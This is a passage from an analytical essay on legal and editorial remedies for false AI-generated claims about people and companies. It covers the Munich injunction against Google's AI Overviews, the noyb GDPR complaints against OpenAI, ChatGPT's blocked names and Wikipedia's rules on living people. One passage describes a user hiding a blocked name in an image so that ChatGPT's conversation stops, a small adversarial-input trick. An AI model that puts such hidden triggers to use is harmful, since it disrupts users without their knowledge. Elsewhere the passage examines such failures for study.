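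The plaintiffs are companies, so the case concerns people only indirectly. German law protects a company's reputation through a right modelled on the general right of personality, which protects people, and the court took its rules on truth and opinion from cases about both companies and people. The ruling is also an interim injunction, granted on limited evidence without a full trial, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). In July 2026, *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, an entry in the case tracker Digital Policy Alert, listed the injunction as in force and showed no later decision.

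### How the summaries mixed up the companies

The first publisher owns twelve imprints and runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history. When a user typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, a search for the suggested phrase produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, the same search produced a different summary that also began with "Yes" and also mentioned unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember.

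Some of these accusations came from material about two other companies, one of which has a similar name. Both summaries cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. The second summary said Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" the similarly named company. A program that scored those words for tone would find nothing negative in them, but they attached another company's bad record to the publisher.

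On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied the same day that it could not process the emailed copy of the complaint and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

### Ten statements and their results

The court started from a rule that German judges have long applied. People and companies generally have to tolerate a factual claim that damages their reputation if it is true, but not if it is false. In an earlier case, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false summary, but it dismissed a surgeon's suit because the summary turned out not to be false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

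In interim proceedings the parties do not need full proof. They only have to make their facts credible, for example with a sworn statement.

| Statement about the publishers | Fact or opinion | Who had to show what | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion with a factual core | The court examined the facts behind the opinion | A sworn statement denied any link to the other companies; Google offered customer reviews | Banned |
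| They are connected with the two other companies | Fact | The court did not assign the burden | The same sworn statement; Google gave no substantive reply | Banned |
| They lure customers into paid subscriptions unawares | Mainly opinion | The court examined the facts behind the opinion | Reviews complained about service, not about unwitting subscriptions | Banned |
| The first publisher bills for services after phone calls that never took place | Fact | The court did not assign the burden | The law firm's article, which was about somebody else | Banned |
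| They demand payment from customers who have already paid | Fact | Google had to show that it was true | Anonymous reviews | Banned |
| They often change names and web addresses to avoid identification | Fact | Google had to show that it was true | Anonymous reviews and forum posts | Banned |
| They do not unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Fact | Google had to show that it was true | Anonymous reviews | Banned |
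| Nobody can reach them by phone, and they ignore letters | Fact | Google had to show that it was true | Anonymous reviews | Banned |
| They work with a particular debt-collection company | Fact | The publishers had to show that it was false | The sworn statement did not mention it | Allowed |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | At most a conclusion that readers might draw | Nobody | The court found the statement in neither summary | Allowed |

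The court may have been wrong about the last statement. The first summary, which LG München I reproduces as an image, ends by warning readers about a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. That warning is almost word for word what the publishers wanted the court to ban. Perhaps the judges read the sentence as describing the scam rather than the publishers, but they did not explain this.

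The judges treated the statement as something readers might infer, and held that a court can ban an unstated claim only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. Otherwise a writer would have to foresee and reject every conclusion readers might draw. Cyril Tolley might have met this test, since the jury found that readers of the chocolate advertisement would infer that he had consented to it, which is a factual claim.

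### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The court reversed the burden of proof for four of the claims because they could seriously damage the publishers' business. It took this rule from sections 186 and 187 of the German Criminal Code. Section 186 makes it an offence to spread a disparaging factual claim about someone unless the claim is provably true. Google therefore had to show it was credible that the publishers demanded money twice, hid behind changing names, withheld paid content and ignored their customers.

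Google had some evidence for the summary's claims. On several rating sites, customers of the first publisher complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. In forums, people described unjustified payment reminders, late deliveries and changes of name and web address. The court accepted that some of the claims might come from such reviews. But the reviews were written by unknown users, and review sites do not normally check whether a review is true before publishing it. Google had also not shown that it or its AI had examined the claims at all.

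The claim about the debt collector was less serious. Many ordinary companies use debt collectors, and the court did not think working with one was damaging enough to reverse the burden of proof. The publishers therefore had to make it credible that the claim was false. They offered nothing to show this, so Google may repeat the claim.

The court let the debt collector claim stand, though it cited no evidence that the publishers used this collector, and banned other claims that had some support in customer reviews. The claims differed in seriousness, which determined who would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. Stronger evidence might have changed either result. The claim about locked content might have survived if Google had produced statements from named customers whose paid content remained locked, and the court might have banned the debt collector claim if the sworn statement had denied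 any dealings with the collector.

Suppose a chatbot states that Ines Hallworth takes bribes and that she buys her equipment from a particular shop, and nobody has evidence for or against either claim. Under the Munich rule, a developer would have to withdraw the bribery claim but could keep the shop claim until she showed it was false. A tone filter would give the same results here, but it would still block the bribery claim even if a court later convicted her.

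Reversing the burden of proof can suppress accurate warnings. The court called the four claims untrue only "in procedural terms", meaning that Google had failed to support them. It did not find that the publishers always answer their post. If they ignore customers, a summary cannot lawfully report this as fact until someone provides better evidence than anonymous reviews, and dissatisfied customers of a small company may never do so. The American Hepps rule avoids this problem, but it can leave a falsely accused person without a remedy.

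The court also judged the debt-collector claim apart from its context. The first summary listed it among the features of the alleged scam, so readers could easily take it to mean that the publishers used debt collectors to enforce baseless demands. A filter that estimates the seriousness of each sentence separately would miss that implication, much as Fry's barrister missed the harm in the drawing of Tolley.

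### Opinions that rest on false facts

The statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices combined a factual claim, that many people knew of such practices, with a judgement that the practices were dubious. German courts treat a mixture like this as opinion if the judgement dominates and separating the two would distort the meaning. This usually helps the speaker, because the constitution protects even harsh, exaggerated and poorly reasoned opinions.

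Google still lost on this statement. The court weighed the damage to the publishers against Google's interest in expressing the opinion, and asked whether the opinion rested on true facts. It rested mainly on the supposed connection with the two other companies, which the sworn statement denied. PPC Land reports that the sworn statement came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association, although the official text blacks out the name. Neither the pages linked in the summary nor the customer reviews mentioned a connection, and Google offered no evidence of one.

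A truth filter can use the same method. It cannot test whether Hallworth is untrustworthy, but it can check the reason a chatbot gives for calling her that. The opinion can stay if it is based on her forgery conviction, which is real. If the chatbot cites the invented bribery conviction instead, the filter should remove both the false claim and the opinion, because removing only the claim would leave readers with a bad impression of her and without the information they need to question it.

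Opinions without reasons are harder to deal with. In March 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, allowed a critical rating although its author had given no checkable reasons. The Munich court said this did not help Google, whose summary had given false reasons. A chatbot that simply called the publishers dubious might therefore have been in a stronger legal position while telling its readers less, so developers should not copy that part of the law.

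The court also gave Google's opinion less weight because a computer program had produced it, so it did not express any person's conviction, and because offering AI summaries is mainly a business activity. This seems reasonable when considering only Google's own freedom of speech. But people who search for a company's name and "scam" may be about to pay a bill, and they have an interest in an honest assessment, whether a person or a program wrote it. The court did not weigh that interest separately. Doing so would not have changed the result here, since nobody benefits from a warning about the wrong company, but it could matter if the facts behind a machine's opinion were true.

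The court's line between fact and opinion is also debatable. It classed the claim about subscription traps as mainly opinion, although evidence could show whether customers had signed up without realising it. The publishers won on this statement anyway, because Google's reviews did not describe any such subscriptions.

### Why Google could compare the summaries with their sources

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. German law distinguishes a *direct interferer*, who causes a violation, from an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that the internet is unusable without search engines, and that they cannot easily investigate a complaint because they have no contact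 with the people who wrote the pages they list.

The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer for its AI Overviews because the summaries used their own wording and structure, confirmed the user's suspicion with a "Yes" that no search result contained and, above all, included claims that appeared on no linked page. The court also thought people could manage without AI summaries, since ordinary links already make the internet usable. An injunction against a direct interferer does not require fault, so the publishers, unlike Robby Starbuck in Delaware, did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew.

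The reasons for sparing search engines from checking did not apply, because Google could compare each summary with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them or finding out whether the pages were true. In this case, somebody checking the law firm's article would have seen that it named neither publisher, so it could not support an accusation against them.

Google had not made this comparison even after the complaints. The court left open whether the duty to check a particular summary begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google had argued that the complaints did not reveal one, since it could not know at first sight that the companies were unconnected. The court answered that such a limit might leave people without a remedy. They could not sue the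 owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claim, and Google would not have to act until the falsehood was obvious.

A comparison like this could also protect individuals. UTS (2026), a comment from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an AI Overview that named a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of a child who disappeared in 1970. The newspaper had credited the illustrator for a picture drawn for its article about the case. As with Jeffrey Battle, a search for the name in the source would have seemed to support the claim, so the comparison has to establish whom the source accuses.

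Comparing a summary with its sources does not detect errors in the sources, so a faithful summary of an invented customer review would pass. The court dealt with this by also asking whether anonymous reviews were good enough evidence for such serious claims. A claim that some customers had complained in online reviews would be easier to support, although the court did not rule on such wording.

The comparison can also reject true statements. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi found that AI Overviews using Gemini 3, the current model at the time, answered 91% of questions correctly, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. About 51% of all answers were therefore correct but unsupported. A filter that required support from the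 linked pages would have blocked them unless it could find better sources. Blocking so many correct answers is excessive for harmless subjects, but it may be reasonable for accusations, which the court's rule on the burden of proof already treats more strictly.

### The reader's chance to check

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check a summary through its links. The court was prepared to accept that users can check, but held that someone who makes a false claim is liable for it even if readers could disprove it with further research. German press law applies the same principle to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A correct article inside does not excuse a false headline that is complete and understandable by itself.

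The court found that the summaries were complete in this sense and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to investigate. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page anyway. Judge Durkin made a similar point about links in Keene's case that September.

Some evidence suggests that few users would have checked. Research on 300,000 search terms, cited by PPC Land, found that clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. This fits the court's view that many users treat the summary as the answer, though it does not measure how often people check a surprising accusation.

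Even a careful reader who opened the law firm's article could have been misled. The article warned about a different company, but the second summary had given that company as another name for Verlagshaus24, so the article might have seemed to confirm the accusation.

### The Berlin ruling and other criticism

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of AI summaries. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor wanted to stop Google's AI features from mentioning its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had merely created a new format for search results, and that a reasonably attentive user would recognise that the text summarised other people's pages, even if it did not expressly refer to them. It also held that Google did not decisively influence the content, which depended on what others had published.

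The two results are compatible. The Berlin case was a trade mark case about whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that the Berlin summaries apparently matched their sources reasonably well, whereas the Munich summaries had invented a connection. The courts did disagree about what users understand and how far Google controls the text. The Berlin reasoning on control is hard to apply to the Munich facts, because other people's pages cannot determine a claim that none of them contains.

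The law firm Grünecker is more sympathetic to Google. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) points out that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and questions whether putting the result into sentences should make it the company's own statement. The objection is fair where a summary repeats its sources accurately. Grünecker also thinks the duty to check after a complaint may affect companies more than the question of authorship does. Companies that are liable for every generated answer may moderate too strictly.

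In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Giovanni Vetrugno, a teaching assistant in private law in Milan, welcomes the ruling. He groups it with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees them converging on liability for AI output. The Berlin ruling does not fit this pattern. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle part of the disagreement, although that case concerns unfair competition.

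### The corrected summary

Grünecker's worry about overly strict moderation is plausible, because Google could most easily avoid such disputes by refusing every search that combines a company's name with "scam". However, the injunction prohibits only particular claims about the two publishers and does not require such refusals. Under the court's rule on truth, Google could still report a damaging fact about the publishers if it had the evidence.

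By the time of the judgment, the same search produced new summaries with an express warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company mentioned in a similar context. This corrected the error about the publisher and kept the warning about the other company for people who had received its bills. A tone filter might well have blocked the new summaries because they still called a company dubious. That accusation also needs support, but unlike the original one, it was about the company in the law firm's article.

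Google said the change came from a machine learning revision and argued that the court no longer needed to act. The court disagreed because the summaries vary from one search to the next, and Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Under the injunction, each repetition could cost Google up to €250,000.

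## The false birthday and the blocked names in ChatGPT

Libel law protects reputation, so it rarely helps someone whose birthday a chatbot gets wrong, but European data protection law also covers such errors. On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name him, but Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

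Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused because it had no way to correct the date. It said it could filter or block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not tell him what data it held on him or where the wrong date came from, although EU law gives people a right to know.

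A tone filter would have passed all the wrong dates. Models in experiments also guess birthdays, and most of these guesses are probably harmless. But banks and border officials often use birth dates to distinguish people with the same name, so even a wrong birthday could occasionally matter.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d), reproduced by the Carter Center, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering what they use the data for.

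Article 16 gives individuals a matching right to correction. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement, as The DPO Centre's *Article 16* shows. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds. The two most important, listed in Inimõiguste giid's Estonian guide *How to request rectification and erasure of your data*, are that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose or that it processed the data unlawfully.

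None of these rules depends on whether a statement sounds favourable. Ines Hallworth could demand the correction of her invented doctorate as well as her invented bribery conviction. She could not use Article 16 to remove her forgery conviction, because it is accurate. But if an appeal court overturned it, she could have the record completed.

Erasure is different because it can also apply to accurate data. Years from now, Hallworth might argue that people no longer need to know about the forgery. She might not succeed, because the right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. People seldom ask a company to delete true statements that make them look good, so a company that granted every erasure request would remove mostly unfavourable facts, much as a tone filter does.

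A taskforce of European regulators reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT's errors help users avoid misreading its answers but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* adds that OpenAI suggested people ask for erasure when correction was not technically feasible. Erasure is a tolerable substitute for correction when a birthday is wrong, since a chatbot that gives no date misleads nobody, but it is a poor one for someone who needs people to hear the true story.

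Some lawyers doubt that these rights apply to the model itself. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model contains only fragments of words and abstract mathematical representations, not information about particular people. Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 processes the surname "Müller" as one unit, and that the surrounding words often determine which footballer called Müller the model's internal representation refers to. They add that encrypted text looks meaningless but is still personal data for anyone with the key. They concede that a model might generate "Mia Müller has lied" from general associations with the two names, and that the sentence may then refer to nobody.

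*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, October 2026) argues that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On that view, a villain in a short story who happens to share someone's name would probably not count, but an invented answer to "Who is this person?" probably would.

### The complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen

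noyb's second complaint concerned a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, quotes the answer. ChatGPT stated that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

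ChatGPT invented the crime, but Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, with an age gap similar to the one in the story. These correct details make the answer more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognises them may believe the rest. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen worries that some people "think that there is no smoke without fire". A truth filter could also wrongly pass the answer if it checked only whether the details matched the right man. It would have to look for evidence of the murders separately.

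Both complaints rely on Article 5(1)(d), although the wrong birthday is a trivial error and the false murder claim could ruin a life. A tone filter would have blocked only the murder claim, protecting the person who needed it more.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received only a template answer. By the time noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI had released a model that could search the web. noyb accepted that this might make the false story less likely to reappear, but the original conversation still existed. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and *fine-tune* the model (train it further) until its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

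Neither complaint had led to a published decision by autumn 2026. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives a timeline for the birthday complaint. The Austrian authority first attempted conciliation, and in June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems a reply about his data that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and in January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in late October 2026.

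noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint out of Ireland, whose regulator it accuses of protecting companies "by inaction". It named OpenAI's American company as the respondent and argued that the Dublin office, where it found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, did not control the model. By June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead anyway. In late November 2026 noyb listed this complaint as pending too, with no progress recorded since that June. So the regulators have yet to decide whether a company may answer a request to correct one fact by blocking everything about the person.

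### The names that stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI had been blocking names since at least 2023. That year the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data. Binns and Edwards recount that OpenAI responded by applying what Hanff described as a filter on his name. He thought this was inadequate and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not seem to have done.

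In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer", and they soon found five other names it could not write. Whenever one of these names came up, in any context, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's tools for developers. This suggests that a separate filter in ChatGPT stopped any text containing a listed name, and that the models themselves had not learned to avoid the names.

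Brian Hood's name was probably the first of the six to be blocked. Hood, an Australian mayor, had alerted the authorities and journalists to foreign bribery by agents of Securency, a company that printed banknotes. ChatGPT wrote that he had helped bribe officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and had gone to prison for it. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice, the first step towards a defamation suit in Australia.

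Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Browning (2026) writes in *Libel by Chatbot?* that Hood decided not to sue because a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as a whistleblower and cited a judgment praising him. The cost of a lawsuit and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the accusation also influenced him. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear how ChatGPT could have given the correct answer if the block was already in place. In any case, by December 2024 OpenAI apparently had a model that could describe Hood accurately and a filter that prevented ChatGPT from doing so.

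Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned in 2023 that ChatGPT had generated a claim that he sexually harassed students. Another law professor had been using it to research harassment cases. The output cited a nonexistent 2018 Washington Post article, described a trip to Alaska that never happened, and placed Turley at a university where he had never taught. He wrote about the incident that April.

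| Name | Known events before the block | What we know about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over the false bribery conviction | A link to his complaint is very likely |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Published an article about the false harassment claim | A link is likely, but he did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Posted about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | An erasure request is a plausible cause |
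| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | None; he says he never asked for a block | Unknown |
| David Faber, television news anchor | None | Unknown |
| "David Mayer", a name many people share | None | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake |

OpenAI explained only the Mayer block, which it lifted within about a week. A spokesperson said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", but did not say why. For the other names, OpenAI told The New York Times only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*).

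Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* disputes that anyone knows why OpenAI blocked these particular people. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in a comment that the filter dates from Hood's complaint and that OpenAI had never contradicted his reporting. Edwards has good evidence that the filter exists and that it probably began with Hood's complaint. But Techdirt is right that the reasons for blocking each person are not known, because a company's silence confirms very little. A complaint also does not seem to be enough to get a name blocked. Ars Technica tested the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI for libel at the time, and ChatGPT answered normally.

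### What a name block costs

The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but also from saying that he had exposed the crime. Someone who had already read the false accusation could no longer use ChatGPT to learn the truth. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased" after reporting it. The false claims may also have remained in OpenAI's tools for developers, which the filter did not cover.

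Blocking a name also harms other people who share it. David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 aged 94, spent his last years unable to make some trips and payments because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. Nobody has shown a link between his case and ChatGPT's block, but both systems wrongly treated a name as if it identified one person. Ars Technica gives the more ordinary example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

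A name block also interferes with text that ChatGPT did not write. A user who asked it to summarise a news article about the blocked names would probably get an error. A website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation. When a user asked ChatGPT about the picture, the conversation stopped, and the user might not have known why.

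Besides these drawbacks, a name filter that looks only for exact matches can miss false claims about the person it is meant to protect. "The mayor of Hepburn Shire" identifies Hood without using his name, so a false answer with that description might get through.

### The case for an emergency block

A name block may still be the best available short-term option. In early 2023, OpenAI's model falsely described Hood as a convicted criminal, and OpenAI had no reliable way to change that one claim. Each new answer could have reached an employer or a voter who believed it. A filter could stop most of those answers at once, however the question was worded, without retraining the model. Until OpenAI had a better fix, losing accurate information about one mayor was probably the smaller harm.

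This argument weakens with time. Hood's name still stopped ChatGPT in December 2024, about a year and a half after Ars Technica first noticed the problem. An emergency block should have an expiry date, and the developer should tell the person about the block and explain it to users who encounter it. The block should apply only to claims the chatbot makes itself, so that users can still work with documents containing the name.

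A developer can sometimes narrow the block as well. For Schrems, it could in principle suppress only sentences that give his date of birth, although OpenAI said it could not filter that precisely. For Hood, blocking answers that contain both his name and the word "bribery" would not help, because the true and false stories use nearly the same words. To tell them apart, a filter needs evidence of who paid the bribes and who reported them.

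A wrong birthday does too little damage to justify blocking a public figure's name, which removes everything else the model could say about them. Users would lose almost nothing if the model were instructed not to state the date, even if it sometimes failed to follow the instruction.

### Correcting a single fact

Binns and Edwards reviewed several more precise methods in December 2024. One is *retrieval*, which means searching for documents about the person. It suits Hood's case because a court judgment and many news reports describe what he did. The search may find nothing about a private person like Holmen, and the model should then respond that it has no information instead of making up an answer.

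*Knowledge editing* changes the model itself. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located the parts of a language model that produce a particular factual association, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They adjusted the numbers in those parts until the model gave a different answer, and it still gave the new answer when they reworded the question. They later reported inserting tens of thousands of facts. But an edit can make the model worse at other things.

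This method seems to suit Schrems's birthday, where a developer would replace one date with another, but it suits Holmen's case less well. The murder story may not exist in the model as a stable fact, since the model can compose a new story each time somebody asks. If a developer edited out the pond in Trondheim, the next answer might tell a different false story, such as one about a fire in Bergen.

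*Unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain training documents without retraining the whole model. In one approach, developers train the model in segments and save its state along the way, so that they can later redo only the segment that used the unwanted documents. Unlearning tends to make the model worse at other tasks, and the damage generally grows with the amount of material removed. Binns and Edwards expect it to work best for people like Binns, who appear in relatively few documents but whom the model has some information about. For comparison, they note that Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in its first five years of doing so.

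Unlearning deletes information rather than correcting it. It could remove a false newspaper report that the model had learned from, but a hallucination has no such source. If a developer removed the few accurate documents about Holmen, the model would have even less information about him and might invent more.

Binns and Edwards concluded that research on editing and unlearning was at an early stage, and that companies preferred filters because they were simpler. They suggested that a company that cannot satisfy every request should weigh the harm a false claim does against the cost of removing it. By that measure, Holmen's request would come well before Schrems's.

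By June 2026 OpenAI had a procedure that sounds more selective than a name block. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks people which details they want removed and why, and requires examples and proof of identity. The company considers factors including the information's accuracy, age and sensitivity, and whether the public has an interest in it. It mentions information that helps users assess professional services, which could be a reason to keep Hallworth's forgery conviction. OpenAI doesn't explain how it removes information, so it may still use filters.

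OpenAI also says that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and assesses accuracy from the information in the request. This works for a birthday, because Schrems could send a birth certificate. Holmen would have to find documents showing that he had not killed his sons, even though ChatGPT's claim that he had was not based on any evidence. The Munich court placed the burden on Google for accusations that serious.

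## Editorial rules on living people at Wikipedia and in newsrooms

On 26 May 2005 an unregistered user created a short Wikipedia article about the American journalist John Seigenthaler. It correctly said that he had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s, but the rest was false. It said that people had for a time thought he was directly involved in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers, although "nothing was ever proven", that he had lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years, and that he had started one of the country's largest public relations firms.

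Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else. The article stayed up for about four months, until a friend alerted Seigenthaler, and copies on other websites lasted several weeks longer. That December Brian Chase, an operations manager at a Nashville delivery company, admitted he had written it as a joke for a colleague.

A tone filter would have caught the accusation about the assassinations but probably not the claim about the public relations firm. It might also have missed the claim about the years in the Soviet Union, which sounds neutral unless the reader remembers that Lee Harvey Oswald, who killed President Kennedy, had lived there too.

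On 17 December 2005, Wikipedia's editors created a separate policy on biographies of living people. Newsrooms had been writing rules for similar problems long before then.

### Wikipedia's rule on sources

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it has no source or a poor one, "whether the material is negative, positive, neutral, or just questionable". The policy extends Wikipedia's general sourcing rule, which covers anything that someone has challenged or probably would challenge. Because the removal requirement is limited to contentious material, editors don't have to delete an unsourced mention of a famous actor's profession.

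A Wikipedia editor who wants to add or restore a claim has to supply evidence for it. The Munich court put the same burden on Google only for serious accusations, but Wikipedia also applies it to praise. If someone added Ines Hallworth's invented doctorate to an article and another editor doubted it, the claim would have to stay out of the article until a reliable publication confirmed it.

The policy accepts fewer kinds of evidence than a truth filter. Editors may not use court records to support a claim about a living person, although they may sometimes use them to add detail to what a reliable secondary source has reported. If Hallworth's forgery conviction appeared only in the court register, Wikipedia would leave it out. This caution is reasonable because an editor may find the record of someone with the same name, and a conviction that no publication has mentioned may matter little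 to an encyclopedia's readers, though it would matter a great deal to a builder who asked a chatbot whether to hire her.

In the policy, tone is mainly a matter of wording. Editors have to write dispassionately and "let facts alone do the talking". In one of the policy's examples, an article states that John Doe had a messy divorce. If the divorce is important to the article and reliable sources have reported it, editors should keep it but remove the word "messy", whereas a tone filter might remove the whole sentence.

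Wikipedia does act faster on unfavourable claims. Editors should delete an entire page at once if it is unsourced and negative in tone and has no acceptable earlier version. In 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote that editors should aggressively remove any unsourced information, especially negative information about living people. He also told them to remove an unsourced statement that "would be libel if false" rather than leave it up with a note asking for a citation. This test depends on how serious the claim is, and editors can restore the statement once somebody finds a good source.

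According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors considered the rule of thumb "do no harm" while writing the policy. Taken literally, that rule would have excluded many accurate reports of crimes and scandals. The policy instead requires editors to consider the possibility of harm whenever they exercise judgement.

### Public figures, suspects and private people

For public figures, a well-documented allegation or incident belongs in the article if it is noteworthy and relevant, "even if it is negative and the subject dislikes all mention of it". Editors must leave it out if they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources, and if they include it, they must also report any denial. The policy warns against removing appropriate material just because the subject objects, since this would bias the article in that person's favour.

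Suppose several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair, the politician denies it, and a public scandal follows. The article should state that the newspapers reported the allegation, but not that the affair happened, because the reports establish only that the allegation was made. A chatbot that shortens "newspapers alleged that the politician had an affair" to "the politician had an affair" turns a supported claim into an unsupported one.

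The rules give more protection to people who are not public figures. Editors should include only material relevant to what made the person noteworthy, and should generally avoid writing a separate biography of someone known for a minor part in a single event. They must also "seriously consider" leaving out any suggestion that such a person has committed or been accused of a crime, unless a court has convicted them.

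This rule can exclude true, well-supported claims. If prosecutors charged Hallworth with bribery and a newspaper reported it, a truth filter would pass the accurate statement that they had charged her. A Wikipedia editor might leave it out because many readers treat a charge as proof of guilt. The editors later tightened the wording. The version Fox News quoted in September 2025 requires a conviction "for that crime", so Hallworth's forgery conviction would not by itself justify reporting the bribery charge.

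The rule affects charges much as a tone filter would, but it responds to evidence, since a conviction for bribery would satisfy it. Article titles follow a similar pattern. Edit History's *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* explains that the article on George Floyd's death had "Killing" in its title until a jury convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin, and "Murder" afterwards. Both words sound terrible, but only "murder" asserts a particular crime.

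### How well the policy works

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, some people edited his Wikipedia biography to suggest that he had deserved it. The journalist Stephen Harrison, quoted by the writer Molly White, reports that volunteers deleted these edits within minutes or seconds and restricted who could edit the article.

The killing of Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee stabbed in Charlotte, North Carolina, led to a harder dispute that same month. Wikipedia's article about her drew nearly 350 edits in just over 24 hours, according to Fox News. Editors argued over whether the article should exist and voted to keep it. One editor also removed the name of the man charged with killing her, citing the rule on people without a conviction. This shows that editors apply the rule even in a heavily publicized case, but they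 do so through argument, which takes time and may produce different results in similar cases.

The policy has not stopped false claims from appearing. In January 2009, three years after it came into force, vandals changed the articles on the US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that they had died. Wales responded by urging Wikipedia to review edits about living people before the public saw them. That April the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged that some biographies contained errors and smears and that others were too promotional. A tone filter would not have caught the promotional biographies.

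These examples mostly concern articles that many people were watching. Seigenthaler's was an exception, and received only a spelling correction in its first months. Research on political bias in Wikipedia suggests that articles are more neutral when many editors with opposing views work on them. So the policy probably protects a senator better than a building inspector. A chatbot's invented claim about an obscure person is even less likely to be corrected, because it may appear in a private conversation that no one else reads.

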